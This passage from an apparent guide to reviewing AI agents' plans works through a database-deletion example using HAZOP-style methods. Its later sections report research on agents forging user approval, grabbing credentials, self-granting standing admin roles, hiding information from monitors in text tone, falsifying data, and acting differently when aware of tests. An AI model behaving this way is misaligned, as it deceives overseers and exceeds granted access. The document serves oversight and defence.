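*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to training. Standard pretraining teaches a model how text continues but does not directly teach it what happens after an action, and researchers have begun to train for this separately. *WMLLM* (2026) summarizes earlier tests, which found that language models can predict well over short horizons, but that their reliability and long-horizon consistency remain limited without extra structure or training. In an eight-step check, a wrong prediction at step 3 becomes part of the starting state for step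 4.

Models may also be least accurate at predicting the results of faulty steps, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the output of machine-learning programs without running them. Its developers kept failed runs in the training data because a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs. Manuals and tutorials mostly show commands that work, so a general-purpose model trained on them might have a similar bias, though this is a guess.

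*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the state of a realistic system may be too large to fit in a prompt, so whoever selects the context may leave out the facts that decide the outcome. A good model would probably find the fault in step 6 if it were told the table sizes and the free space, but it could not find the paying customers in step 2 unless the prompt mentioned how they connect.

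One study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed reports better results for a related task, in which language models judged plans for robots. The models found at most 90 per cent of the faults, and up to 100 per cent of the faults they reported were real. However, Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

These results suggest using a model to look for harm, but not to decide that a step is safe. The reviewer should use a model that did not write the plan, and give it one command at a time with the manual page and the current facts. The reviewer should ask it to list everything the command would change, including temporary effects, and to quote the sentence in the manual that supports each prediction. "Is this plan safe?" is a poor question because a "yes" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

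If an outcome depends on people or chance, the reviewer should ask for the whole range of possible outcomes. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example of a specially trained model considering several ways a user might reply before predicting one. For a safety check, the replies it discarded may matter more than the one it chose.

### Missing facts, old facts and unknown effects

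Whatever method the reviewer uses, a pass means only that the plan works in the world as the reviewer has described it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, list hidden preconditions among the ways a task can become unsafe, and add that a valid plan may still lead to unsafe actions. They also separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and it is useful to do the same when recording a pass. A validator's approval guarantees that the plan works in the described world, while one successful trial on a copy gives little idea of how often the step would fail.

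Facts also go out of date at different speeds. The example database grows by 10 GB a month, so a three-day-old figure for free space would be wrong by about 1 GB. The list of customers can go out of date sooner, because a single login can make it wrong. The reviewer should write a time beside each fact and measure the fast-changing ones again just before the run. During the run, someone can compare the predictions with what happens.

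When an effect is unknown, the reviewer can first work out whether it matters by checking the limits with the best plausible value and then with the worst. If the verdict is the same both times, the reviewer doesn't need a more exact value. For instance, the engineer doesn't know how large the table's indexes are, but VACUUM FULL runs out of space whether they take up 1 GB or 50 GB.

The location of the archive in step 3 matters. Exporting to other storage would leave 40 GB free on the database's disk. If the export went to the database's own disk, 60 GB of uncompressed records would not fit, and a compressed archive larger than 20 GB would break the limit. The engineer can settle this by asking the agent for the exact path and checking which disk it is on.

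To resolve other unknowns, the reviewer should take a measurement that changes nothing, try the step on a copy, or ask whoever runs that part of the system. If none of these is possible, the reviewer should assume the worst plausible effect. Sometimes the plan can still go ahead with a smaller version of the step, but only if someone can undo it and has shown that the undo works. Otherwise the step should be removed from the plan.

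Until someone tests the backup, it is an unknown of this last kind. In the worst case, last night's backup is unusable and the live database holds the only good copy of every customer's records. Step 4 would then delete some of those records, leaving the company with only an archive of them, also untested. The engineer therefore cannot approve step 4, even with a corrected list of customers, until someone has restored records from the backup.

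## Looking for missing steps, unstated assumptions and safer alternatives

Nobody has shown that the company can restore its backup, and no step in the example plan would show it. A team using guide words could easily overlook this gap because only the optional word "missing" covers absent steps. The perfect-execution check exposed it only because the intent statement requires two usable copies. If a plan and its intent statement both omit something, the reviewer has to go looking for it.

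Three approaches are useful: working backward from the most important steps, asking whether each step is needed, and assuming the plan has failed and explaining why.

### Working backward from what nobody can undo

A backward search starts from the required result and from each step that nobody can undo. For each of these, the reviewer asks four questions:

1. What must be true just before this point?
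2. Which earlier step makes it true?
3. Which earlier step confirms it?
4. Could anything undo it in between?

If no step makes a condition true, the plan either lacks a step or relies on an assumption. The plan lacks a check if no step confirms that the condition is true. The reviewer then asks the same questions about whichever step supplies the condition, and works backward until reaching a fact that someone has measured.

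Predictive human error analysis, a method for foreseeing the mistakes people might make in a task, also treats preconditions separately from steps. One part covers errors in planning the task and ensuring its preconditions are met, and another covers errors in the steps, such as closing the wrong valve. This separation makes sense because a worker can perform every step correctly but start from the wrong state. However, the method lists only two plan errors: ignoring the plan's preconditions and carrying out the wrong plan. Neither helps a reviewer find a precondition that nobody wrote down, which is what the four questions are for.

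The table applies them to step 4, in which the agent deletes the selected customers.

| What must be true before the deletion | What makes it true | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| No paying customer is on the list | Nothing, because step 2 goes by logins | Nothing |
| The archive holds every record on the list | Step 3 | Nothing |
| Someone can load the archive back into a database | Step 3, if the file is sound | Nothing |
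| Last night's backup works | The company's nightly backup job | Nothing |
| No other table depends on these records | Nothing | Nothing |

The rows about the archive and the backup lead to the same missing step, a restore test. Before step 4, someone should load the backup and the archive onto a separate server, count the records in each table, and open a few accounts with the company's own software. It is not enough that the export finished without an error or that a single record can be restored. The tester should compare the whole archive with the live records, and this has to happen before step 4 because the originals will be gone afterwards.

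The fourth question applies here too. If a customer changes a record after the export, the archive will hold the old version when the agent deletes the new one. Step 5 then removes the older backups, which the company would need if it found a fault in the latest one a week later.

The last row of the table is an unstated assumption. Databases often link tables, for example by having each invoice refer to a customer. An administrator can set up the link so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's invoices. Step 3 exports only the customer records, so the invoices would not be in the archive. The engineer can check this in a minute by reading the database's table definitions.

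Working backward from the required result also reveals the fault in step 6, because no earlier step makes room for the new copy of the table.

A backward search can still fail if nobody knows what a step depends on. Comparing the plan with a separate description of the system helps reveal things the plan doesn't mention. Lihou, in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, gives an example from an offshore oil platform. The operating instructions for one line mentioned valve D, but the drawing showed a second valve on the same line, which had no letter and wasn't in the instructions. The HAZOP team concluded that operators probably left this second valve open, so anyone who opened valve D by accident could release hot oil. For the database, the equivalent of the drawing is a list of every table, program and scheduled job that uses the customer records.

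Reviewers also make assumptions. In another study, Lihou's team had no tables showing what the safety switches did, and the process designer could not attend. The team wrote down what it assumed about the switches and checked the list with the designer before each meeting. An engineer can likewise ask an agent to list the assumptions behind its plan. The list will probably be incomplete, because the agent may not notice some of the assumptions it makes.

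### Asking whether each step is needed

Method study is the practice of examining how people do a job in order to improve it. HAZOP grew out of one of its techniques, critical examination. Belludi (2007), in *How to Examine a Process and Ask the Right Questions*, summarises the version of critical examination in Michael Armstrong's *Handbook of Management Techniques*. The examiner finds out what people do, how, when and where they do it, who does it and, most importantly, why. The examiner then asks whether anyone needs to do it at all and, if so, whether there is a better way.

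Lihou traces HAZOP's use of such questions to a 1968 paper by D. M. Elliott and J. M. Owen of ICI. They used the keywords "what", "how", "when" and "where", and recommended "why" to stimulate further thought. The table applies the full set to step 4 and lists the alternatives that each question suggests.

| Question | In the plan | Why? | What else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the step achieve? | Old records leave the table | To make room on the disk | Make room with a larger disk |
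| How? | A permanent deletion | It takes one command | Mark the records as inactive first, and delete them a month later |
| When? | Straight after the export | No reason given | After a restore test, or during the move in six months |
| Where? | In the live database | That is the disk that is filling up | Move the records to a second database |
| Who? | The agent | It wrote the plan | A database administrator, using a list the agent prepares |

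These questions shift the review from whether the step is correct to whether it is necessary. A HAZOP team that asks what would happen if the agent deleted too much has already accepted that the agent will delete something. In critical examination, the team asks what the deletion is for. Its purpose is to free disk space, which has nothing to do with customers, so the engineer can consider any way of freeing space. "How else?" would have been a good question to ask before the Kiro outage, in which the agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment.

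Crawley similarly remarks that the HAZOP that found a written procedure dangerous had in some respects returned to its origins in method study.

A reviewer can also ask why the goal was set. The job has to leave 80 GB free so that the database does not run short of space in the six months before the company moves it. Unlike VACUUM FULL, an ordinary VACUUM usually returns no space to the operating system, but it lets new rows in the same table reuse the space left by deleted rows, and customers can keep working while it runs. Suppose the company deleted the 45 GB of records on the corrected list and ran an ordinary VACUUM. If all the growth were in the customer table, the first 45 GB of new data would fit in the old space. The other 15 GB would reduce free space from 40 to 25 GB by the time of the move, which is still above the 20 GB limit.

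That plan would not achieve the stated result but might still serve its purpose. Only the engineer who made the request could accept the change, and someone would first have to measure which tables are growing.

If asking "what else?" produces no ideas, prompts may help. The INSIDE Project's *The INSET Toolkit* (2001) contains several lists of prompts for chemical plants. The project aimed to have designers avoid hazards at the source instead of adding equipment to control them. One list starts with eliminating the hazard or the task that creates it, then moves to avoiding the situation in which the hazard could do harm, reducing its severity, reducing its likelihood, and keeping people and equipment away from it. Protective measures come last. Among these, the toolkit suggests that passive protection may be better than active, and active better than relying on operators.

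Keeping the records and finding space elsewhere would eliminate the hazard in step 4. Marking records as inactive for a month before deleting them would reduce the severity of a mistake, because somebody could reverse it during that time. Telling the agent to be careful is equivalent to relying on operators. The project warns that nobody has tested or validated its toolkit, so the prompts are worth using as a source of ideas, but a better option may exist even after a reviewer has gone through them all.

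Steps 5 and 7 have no good reason behind them, since neither frees space on the database's disk. The engineer sets them aside to examine separately.

### Supposing that the plan has failed

The reviewer can also imagine that the agent has carried out the plan and one of the unacceptable losses has happened, then try to explain why. Project managers call this a premortem. It is useful because a reviewer asked "what could go wrong?" can easily answer "not much", but explaining a failure requires naming a specific cause.

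The intent statement for the example plan lists three losses, and each suggests something that the plan leaves out:

- The company lost a paying customer's data (L1). The archive was in a storage area that automatically deletes files after 90 days, and nobody noticed the mistake in the list until the fourth month.
- Customers could not use the service (L2). A program that runs once a week expected to find the deleted records and crashed, taking the website with it.
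- Customer data leaked (L3). Far more employees could open the archive than could ever query the database.

These faults may not exist in the real system, but each gives the engineer something to check. To address the leak, the procedure needs a step that limits who can read the archive.

The quality of such stories depends on what the reviewer knows about past failures. Crawley recommends that HAZOP teams read accident databases before they meet. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on AI agents. Before acting, their agent uses a short list of known planning errors to criticise its own plan.

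To make the list, the researchers ran an agent three times on each question in a set and kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts but not others. A language model compared the successful attempts with the failed ones and described the planning errors that caused the failures. A model then merged the descriptions, and the researchers removed the narrowest by hand. Three kinds of error remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, choosing a tool that doesn't suit the job, and checking content too superficially.

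When the agent gets a new task, it writes a plan, checks it against the list of errors, and revises it if it finds one. It can also make a new plan partway through the task and review it in the same way. In one case, the agent was looking for the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch an archived image of the site's banner. When it reviewed this plan, it recognised that its browsing tool could not retrieve images. It read the source code of the archived page instead and found the answer.

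The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require several steps and tools such as a web browser. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Reflexion and Self-Refine are older methods in which an agent criticises what it has already done.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.06% |
| With Reflexion | 49.70% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.70% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.30% |
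| PreFlect without planning again during the task | 51.52% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.18% |

The full version solved 96 tasks, compared with 76 for the basic agent, and raised the cost of the whole test from $46.31 to $54.48. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of tasks solved rose from 50.30 to 59.39 per cent. But without the list, an agent that criticised plans in advance solved only one more task than the older methods. This suggests that a reviewer should look for failures that have happened before as well as imagine new ones.

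More than half of the gain disappeared when the agent could not replan during the task, so much of the benefit depended on changing the plan after something went wrong. An agent that has just deleted the wrong records may not be able to recover that way. GAIA also mostly tests whether an agent finds the right answer, so a bad plan wastes time but seldom destroys anything. The results are encouraging about catching omissions in general, but they provide little evidence about catching dangerous ones.

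The agent found fault with 74.44 per cent of the plans it reviewed, and nearly two thirds of the errors it identified were failures to check a condition. The better score does not show how many of the agent's objections were justified. An engineer who uses a model this way should expect many objections and will have to judge each one.

The example plan contains all three errors on the list. It omits a check of the selected customers against the billing system, uses a command that cannot run in the space available, and treats a finished export as a usable archive.

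### When to stop

A guide-word review ends when the team has applied every guide word to every step, but a search for omissions has no natural end, because any plan leaves out countless things and most of them don't matter. Before starting the search, the reviewer should therefore choose a rule for when to stop.

A reviewer can search backward only from the required result and the irreversible steps, stopping when every condition leads to a measured fact. This focuses the effort where a mistake would be permanent. But it can miss harm that no single irreversible step causes, and the reviewer has to recognise which steps are irreversible, such as sending an email or granting access that someone might use before anyone withdraws it.

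A fixed time limit is simpler, and it guarantees that the search will end. The INSIDE Project advises people who are short of time to start with the parts of a process that could cause the most harm. But time may run out while the search is still producing results. If the last ten minutes turned up a serious omission, the reviewer should carry on.

Crawley warns that mental fatigue can hit a HAZOP team suddenly, possibly in less than five minutes. The signs are a lack of constructive discussion and slow responses to prompts. When these appear, he advises stopping at once, even halfway through a part of the plant, because trying to revive the discussion will probably fail.

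The reviewer can also bring in a second searcher and stop when that person finds nothing new. Unlike the other rules, this one gives some evidence about what is still missing. Crawley suggests a rough model for a HAZOP team that has two chances to notice the same hazard. If S is the chance of success each time and F the chance of failure, the possible outcomes are:

*S² + 2FS + F² = 1*

The team notices the hazard both times with probability S², once with probability 2FS, and never with probability F². Crawley calls this last outcome unlikely but real. By the same arithmetic, two searchers who would each miss 30 per cent of a plan's omissions would together miss 9 per cent.

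That figure is too optimistic if the searchers tend to miss the same things. Two colleagues who both believe that every customer logs in will both overlook the customers who never do. The agents in *Confident and Wrong* repeated their misreadings consistently, so two runs of one model are likely to have even more omissions in common. A careless second searcher who finds nothing would also satisfy the rule, because they found nothing new. The second searcher should work without seeing the first list, and the result should count only if the second list includes most of the serious omissions on the first.

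Combining the three works better than using any one alone. The reviewer should trace every irreversible step back to measured facts, however long it takes, and have a second person repeat that part. Everything else can have a fixed time limit. The engineer sets this at 30 of the 90 minutes, which is a judgement and not a figure from any study.

### Whether this turns a review into a redesign

HAZOP practitioners have good reason to be wary of alternatives. Crawley complains that project managers seem to think of HAZOP as a problem-solving exercise when it is an audit, and argues that the project team should have dealt with the major problems in earlier studies. A review team that starts redesigning may never finish its review, and it may be too late to change much. Lihou notes that when a HAZOP of the detailed drawings reveals a fault in the basic concept, economic factors often limit the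 fixes available.

Both points assume that a project has an earlier stage for considering alternatives. Lihou recommends a separate study of the concept, before the detailed drawings exist. It begins with what each item of equipment should achieve and ends with "Why is this the best way to achieve our aim?" In his experience, HAZOP teams that slavishly follow the classical sequence often never get to such questions. A plan that an agent wrote a minute ago has had no earlier study, and changing it takes almost no effort until the agent starts to carry it out.

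The objection is stronger against a reviewer who writes the new plan, because that reviewer has become the planner and nobody independent has checked the result. It is better to record an alternative in a sentence or two, along with the harm it would avoid. The requester can then decide whether to pursue it, and the planner can work out the details.

Crawley's paper describes a HAZOP that led to a redesign in roughly this way. The Clyde oil platform was designed with a two-way diverter, a device that vents shallow pockets of high-pressure gas during drilling. The HAZOP found that the two-way arrangement was unreliable and that its bends would erode. As a result, Clyde became the first platform in the world to drill with a single diverter. But the simpler design needed its own detailed analysis, covering matters such as the pressure balance in the well.

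A new plan needs the same checks as the old one. The INSIDE Project considers it vital to reassess new alternatives against the project's constraints, and Lihou recommends checking open-ended remedies for adverse effects on other parts of the plant.

Asking about alternatives early also helps. If the engineer had first asked whether the company could enlarge the disk, there would have been no need to work out how much space VACUUM FULL takes.

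### A less drastic plan for the database

The engineer now has two alternatives to compare. One keeps the deletion but replaces VACUUM FULL with a tool that rewrites the table while customers use it. This avoids the long lock but needs more disk space. With the corrected list, the new copy of the table would take up about 135 GB, and 20 GB must stay free throughout. The disk has 40 GB free, so the company would first have to enlarge it by 115 GB.

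The other alternative is to enlarge the disk and delete nothing. The company rents the disk from a cloud provider, which says the disk can be enlarged while in use. Nobody had suggested this because the database was going to move in six months. Adding 40 GB would bring the free space to exactly 80 GB, but the database grows by about 2.5 GB a week, so the second reading would be below 80 GB. Adding 50 GB would leave 90 GB free at first and about 30 GB by the time of the move.

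The engineer sends the agent this outline and asks for the exact commands:

1. Restore last night's backup to a separate server and compare it with the live database.
2. Enlarge the disk on that server while its copy of the database is running.
3. Enlarge the live disk by 50 GB.
4. Measure the free space, and measure it again a week later.
5. Erase the copy on the separate server.

The restore test stays in the plan even though the agent no longer deletes any customer records, because an error in enlarging the disk could damage the live database. The test also creates a new risk, because anyone who can log in to the separate server can read a full copy of the customer data until the server is erased. The company therefore has to restrict access before step 1 and confirm the erasure after step 5. The intent statement does not permit restoring a backup, enlarging a disk or erasing a server,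 so the agent will need new approval for all three.

The outline has no equivalent of the old steps 5 and 7, but the engineer still does not know why the agent proposed them.

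## Looking for steps that serve a different goal

Two steps in the agent's original plan are still unexplained. Step 5 deletes old backups, which frees no space on the full disk, and step 7 includes a standing administrator role, which serves no part of the request. The agent may have made two mistakes, or the plan may be misaligned and serve some other goal.

Where a reviewer should look depends on whether a plan's flaws are mistakes or serve a different goal. Mistakes occur regardless of what the reviewer will check, so if the four most conspicuous steps of a plan are sound, the other four are slightly more likely to be sound too. This is much weaker evidence if the planner has learned in training what people check, or wants something they would refuse. The flaws may then be wherever review is weakest, such as in a routine clean-up step near the end. A reviewer who can examine only some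 steps closely should pick a few of them at random, because the planner can't predict which ones will be checked and so can't learn to keep flaws out of them.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that produced a flaw of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results, to train a language model to decide loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

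The trained model almost never mentioned nationality, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it noted "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same figures, it wrote that the margin "needs careful consideration".

The penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began. Whatever the cause, the bias ended up in the tone, which the check did not cover.

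### Where another goal can come from

The best-documented source of such steps is a misread request, especially a misreading of what the requester allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish and to assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Before releasing Astra in September, the company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 of these flags (0.063 per cent of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135 per cent). Less serious flags, many of them for overstated success, were far more common, at 13.62 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.46 per cent for Sol.

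One of Astra's serious cases resembles step 7. A user asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests, and merge the changes if certain conditions were met. Astra enabled every action available in the helper's connections to the chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper to run.

Rates are much higher when a task leaves room for misunderstanding. OpenAI also tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models did something harmful that nobody had asked for, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first.

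| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, which fits the explanation that Sol often misjudged what the user allowed. A system pursuing its own goal would have had less reason to change.

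Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish some version of the user's task in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. If a plan cites someone's approval, the reviewer should confirm it with that person.

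Steps that serve a different goal can also come from training, which can reward only what a program or a rater can measure. A model may learn to raise that measure without doing what people wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of Anthropic's training tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so they rewarded the model for guessing one or creating a new access key. The habit carried over to other tasks with a login screen, where every production model Anthropic tested tried to get credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 tampered with the system more seriously in about 20 per cent of runs. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use training environments rewarded such tricks or left openings for them, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training. A planner with this history might ask for an administrator role only because missing access had lowered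 its reward before.

Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour can change how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test on one task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Mentioning the benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The test was quick, and peralice calls it tentative.

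There is the least evidence for steps that serve a goal of the system's own. OpenAI has a separate, higher flag for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received one in the replay. Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. The closest case comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results OpenAI includes in its card. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare. This suggests that the false labels served some idea of welfare, but the results do not establish what the model was trying to do.

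Low rates in such tests are weak reassurance, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 to 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that its results were not substantial evidence either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, and objects that Anthropic does not estimate how this changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

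A step can also serve the developer's goal rather than the requester's. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that made it less effective at some machine-learning work without telling the user. The company backed down after researchers criticised it.

### Four tests

None of the following tests requires the reviewer to know where a goal came from.

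The simplest method is to cross out one step at a time and ask whether the rest of the plan would still meet the aim, including every limit in the intent statement. The limits matter because a precaution adds nothing to the result and would otherwise look unnecessary. Without step 3, the disk would have the same amount of free space, but the company would have no archive, so the step has a purpose. Removing step 5 or step 7 would also leave the free space unchanged, but it would make the company safer.

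Many innocent plans fail this test. The agent may have added a step out of habit from other jobs, or read "free space" as space on any storage, which would explain step 5. The test can also miss a harmful purpose inside a necessary step. If the agent had chosen its selection rule to get rid of one customer, the plan would still need step 2.

The reviewer should also ask who would gain an ability from each permission, copy and deletion, and who would lose one. Step 7 gives the agent access that outlasts the job and gives the company nothing it asked for. Step 3 benefits anyone who can open the archive. Step 5 might reduce a storage bill, but the company could no longer restore last month's data or see what has changed since. An innocent plan can also fail this check. For example, an agent that expects the disk to fill again may request a standing role so that nobody has to grant access twice.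 Whatever the motive, the engineer can refuse the role and offer access that expires.

Some harm comes only from a combination of steps that are each acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues similarly define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy in which at least two steps are necessary together but insufficient alone. Five steps of the example plan change something, which makes ten pairs to check. If the list of customers were correct, deleting their records would be tolerable while older backups still held them, and deleting older backups would be tolerable while the records were still in the database. If the agent did both, the archive would be the only copy once the company replaced its latest backup. A harmless combination can also look harmful. For example, moving a service to a new server involves copying all the data and then deleting the original. This looks like theft followed by destruction,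 so the reviewer has to find out who controls the new server.

Finally, the reviewer can give the original request to other planners, without showing them the plan, and look for steps that only one of them proposes. Models can behave differently on the same tasks. In OpenAI's replay, Sol received more than twice as many serious flags as Astra on identical tasks, while Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. But the plan that differs from the others may be the best one. If three planners delete records and the fourth enlarges the disk, the fourth may simply have better information about the disk. Planners may also share a misreading or a fault in training, as the Claude models did at the login screen, so their agreement can mislead too. At least one of the plans should therefore come from a person or from another developer's model.

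The engineer asks a database administrator and a model from another company for their own procedures. The model's procedure also deletes old backups, based on the same loose reading of "free space", while the administrator's leaves them alone. Neither procedure gives the agent a lasting role. Step 5 now looks more like a common misreading, but step 7 remains unexplained.

### Whether the judge should see the planner's reasons

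A planner can usually give a reason for an unnecessary step, and a good reason may persuade the reviewer to keep the step. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., October 2026) describes RuleGraph, a system for robots whose instructions may mix harmless requests with harmful ones. RuleGraph withholds the planner's reasons from its judge.

RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts and judges each part in the context of the whole. It then looks for parts that are acceptable alone but hazardous together, and removes the fewest needed to break the combination. If it cannot identify which to remove, it rejects every part of the combination. It then writes a plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans in stages. The planner must explain how each plan avoids harm, but the judge never receives the explanation, so its verdict depends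 on what the plan does.

The researchers tested RuleGraph on 70 wholly harmful instructions and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless and harmful requests. A correct response refused the harmful parts and completed all the harmless ones. The comparison included the earlier safety systems RoboGuard and SafePlan, and every system used GPT-4o.

| System | Attack succeeded: harmful | Attack succeeded: mostly mixed | Correct response: harmful | Correct response: mostly mixed |
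|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleGraph | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 83.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 19.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| One plan and one judge | 4.3% | 14.4% | 87.1% | 18.6% |
| No safety check | 98.6% | 100.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions, so it did not block attacks by refusing everything. When attackers could see each system's internal decisions and adapt, RuleGraph still blocked every attack on the harmful set, while the other three defences let through 5.7 to 10.0 per cent. But zero successful attacks in 97 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3 per cent.

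One instruction used a routine audit as a cover story for having the robot take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet. RuleGraph refused the instruction, but SafePlan accepted it as an audit and made moving the detector its goal, so its final check confirmed that the plan did so.

The study does not show how much hiding the explanation contributed, or how much checking combinations did, because its only test of a reduced version kept both. In that test, a single planning loop handled all the rules at once. Two of the 97 attacks succeeded, and correct responses fell to 67.0 per cent. The harmful aims also came from the people giving the instructions, so the study did not test a planner with a harmful aim of its own.

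Reading the reasons can help because actions alone often don't show whether a flaw is deliberate or an honest mistake. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to a model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it answers or acts) generally did much better than monitors with access only to its actions and answers.

In an incident at Anthropic, an agent refused to post a code review without an order from the user. Fable 5.1 noted that a new session's opening message "may be treated as the user's instruction", then started a session with a message that claimed to come from the user. Without the note, that message would have looked like an ordinary order.

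However, working notes are becoming less dependable. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their notes, such as avoiding certain words. In notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In some other tests, information the researchers inserted changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a seemingly unrelated reason in its notes. Anthropic found unfaithful reasoning slightly more often in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, though less often than in Mythos 5.

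This also weakens OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replay from the models' notes, so Astra's count may be lower partly because its notes reveal less. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and Astra's longer notes were mostly as informative as Sol's, so notes are still worth reading when a task takes a lot of reasoning.

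The reviewer should write down a verdict on each step before reading the reasons for it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain an action before an overseer rates it can make some reward hacking more likely. When the reviewer does read the reasons, an admission of harm should count against a step at once, but a justification should clear it only if it contains a fact that the reviewer can check. Asking the agent about a step afterwards is no substitute for this review. The agent might apologise for step 7 and call it an oversight, but Breunig argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything.

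### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves in advance

Reviewers have less to find if training gives the planner no reason to hide anything across several steps. This is the aim of MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two methods differ in what the agent learns to maximise at each step:

*Ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

*MONA: r₁ + a₁*

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The overseer's approval, a₁, is an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the job. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Under ordinary training, an agent can be rewarded for a first step that is useful only because it sets up a trick in the third. With MONA, the trick adds nothing to the first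 step's reward, so training gives the agent no incentive to set it up.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three settings. For the loan applications, the MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions. In a programming task, the agent wrote tests and then code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so it earned a high reward for bad code. The MONA agent earned less reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

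The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

An agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until the game was over. MONA also does not prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers, so each step has to be small enough for someone to judge. It removes an incentive but cannot guarantee that the model has not picked up a hidden aim elsewhere. The evidence comes from a small language model on two-step tasks and from the grid,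 all designed to provoke the problem. In early 2025 its developers did not recommend it for the systems of the time, which they thought posed too little danger to justify its drawbacks.

The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon began to hide nationality in the tone again. If a company trains its agents on reviewers' approvals, those reviewers should approve a step only when they understand how it helps, not because a trial run ended well.

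### One plan, several goals

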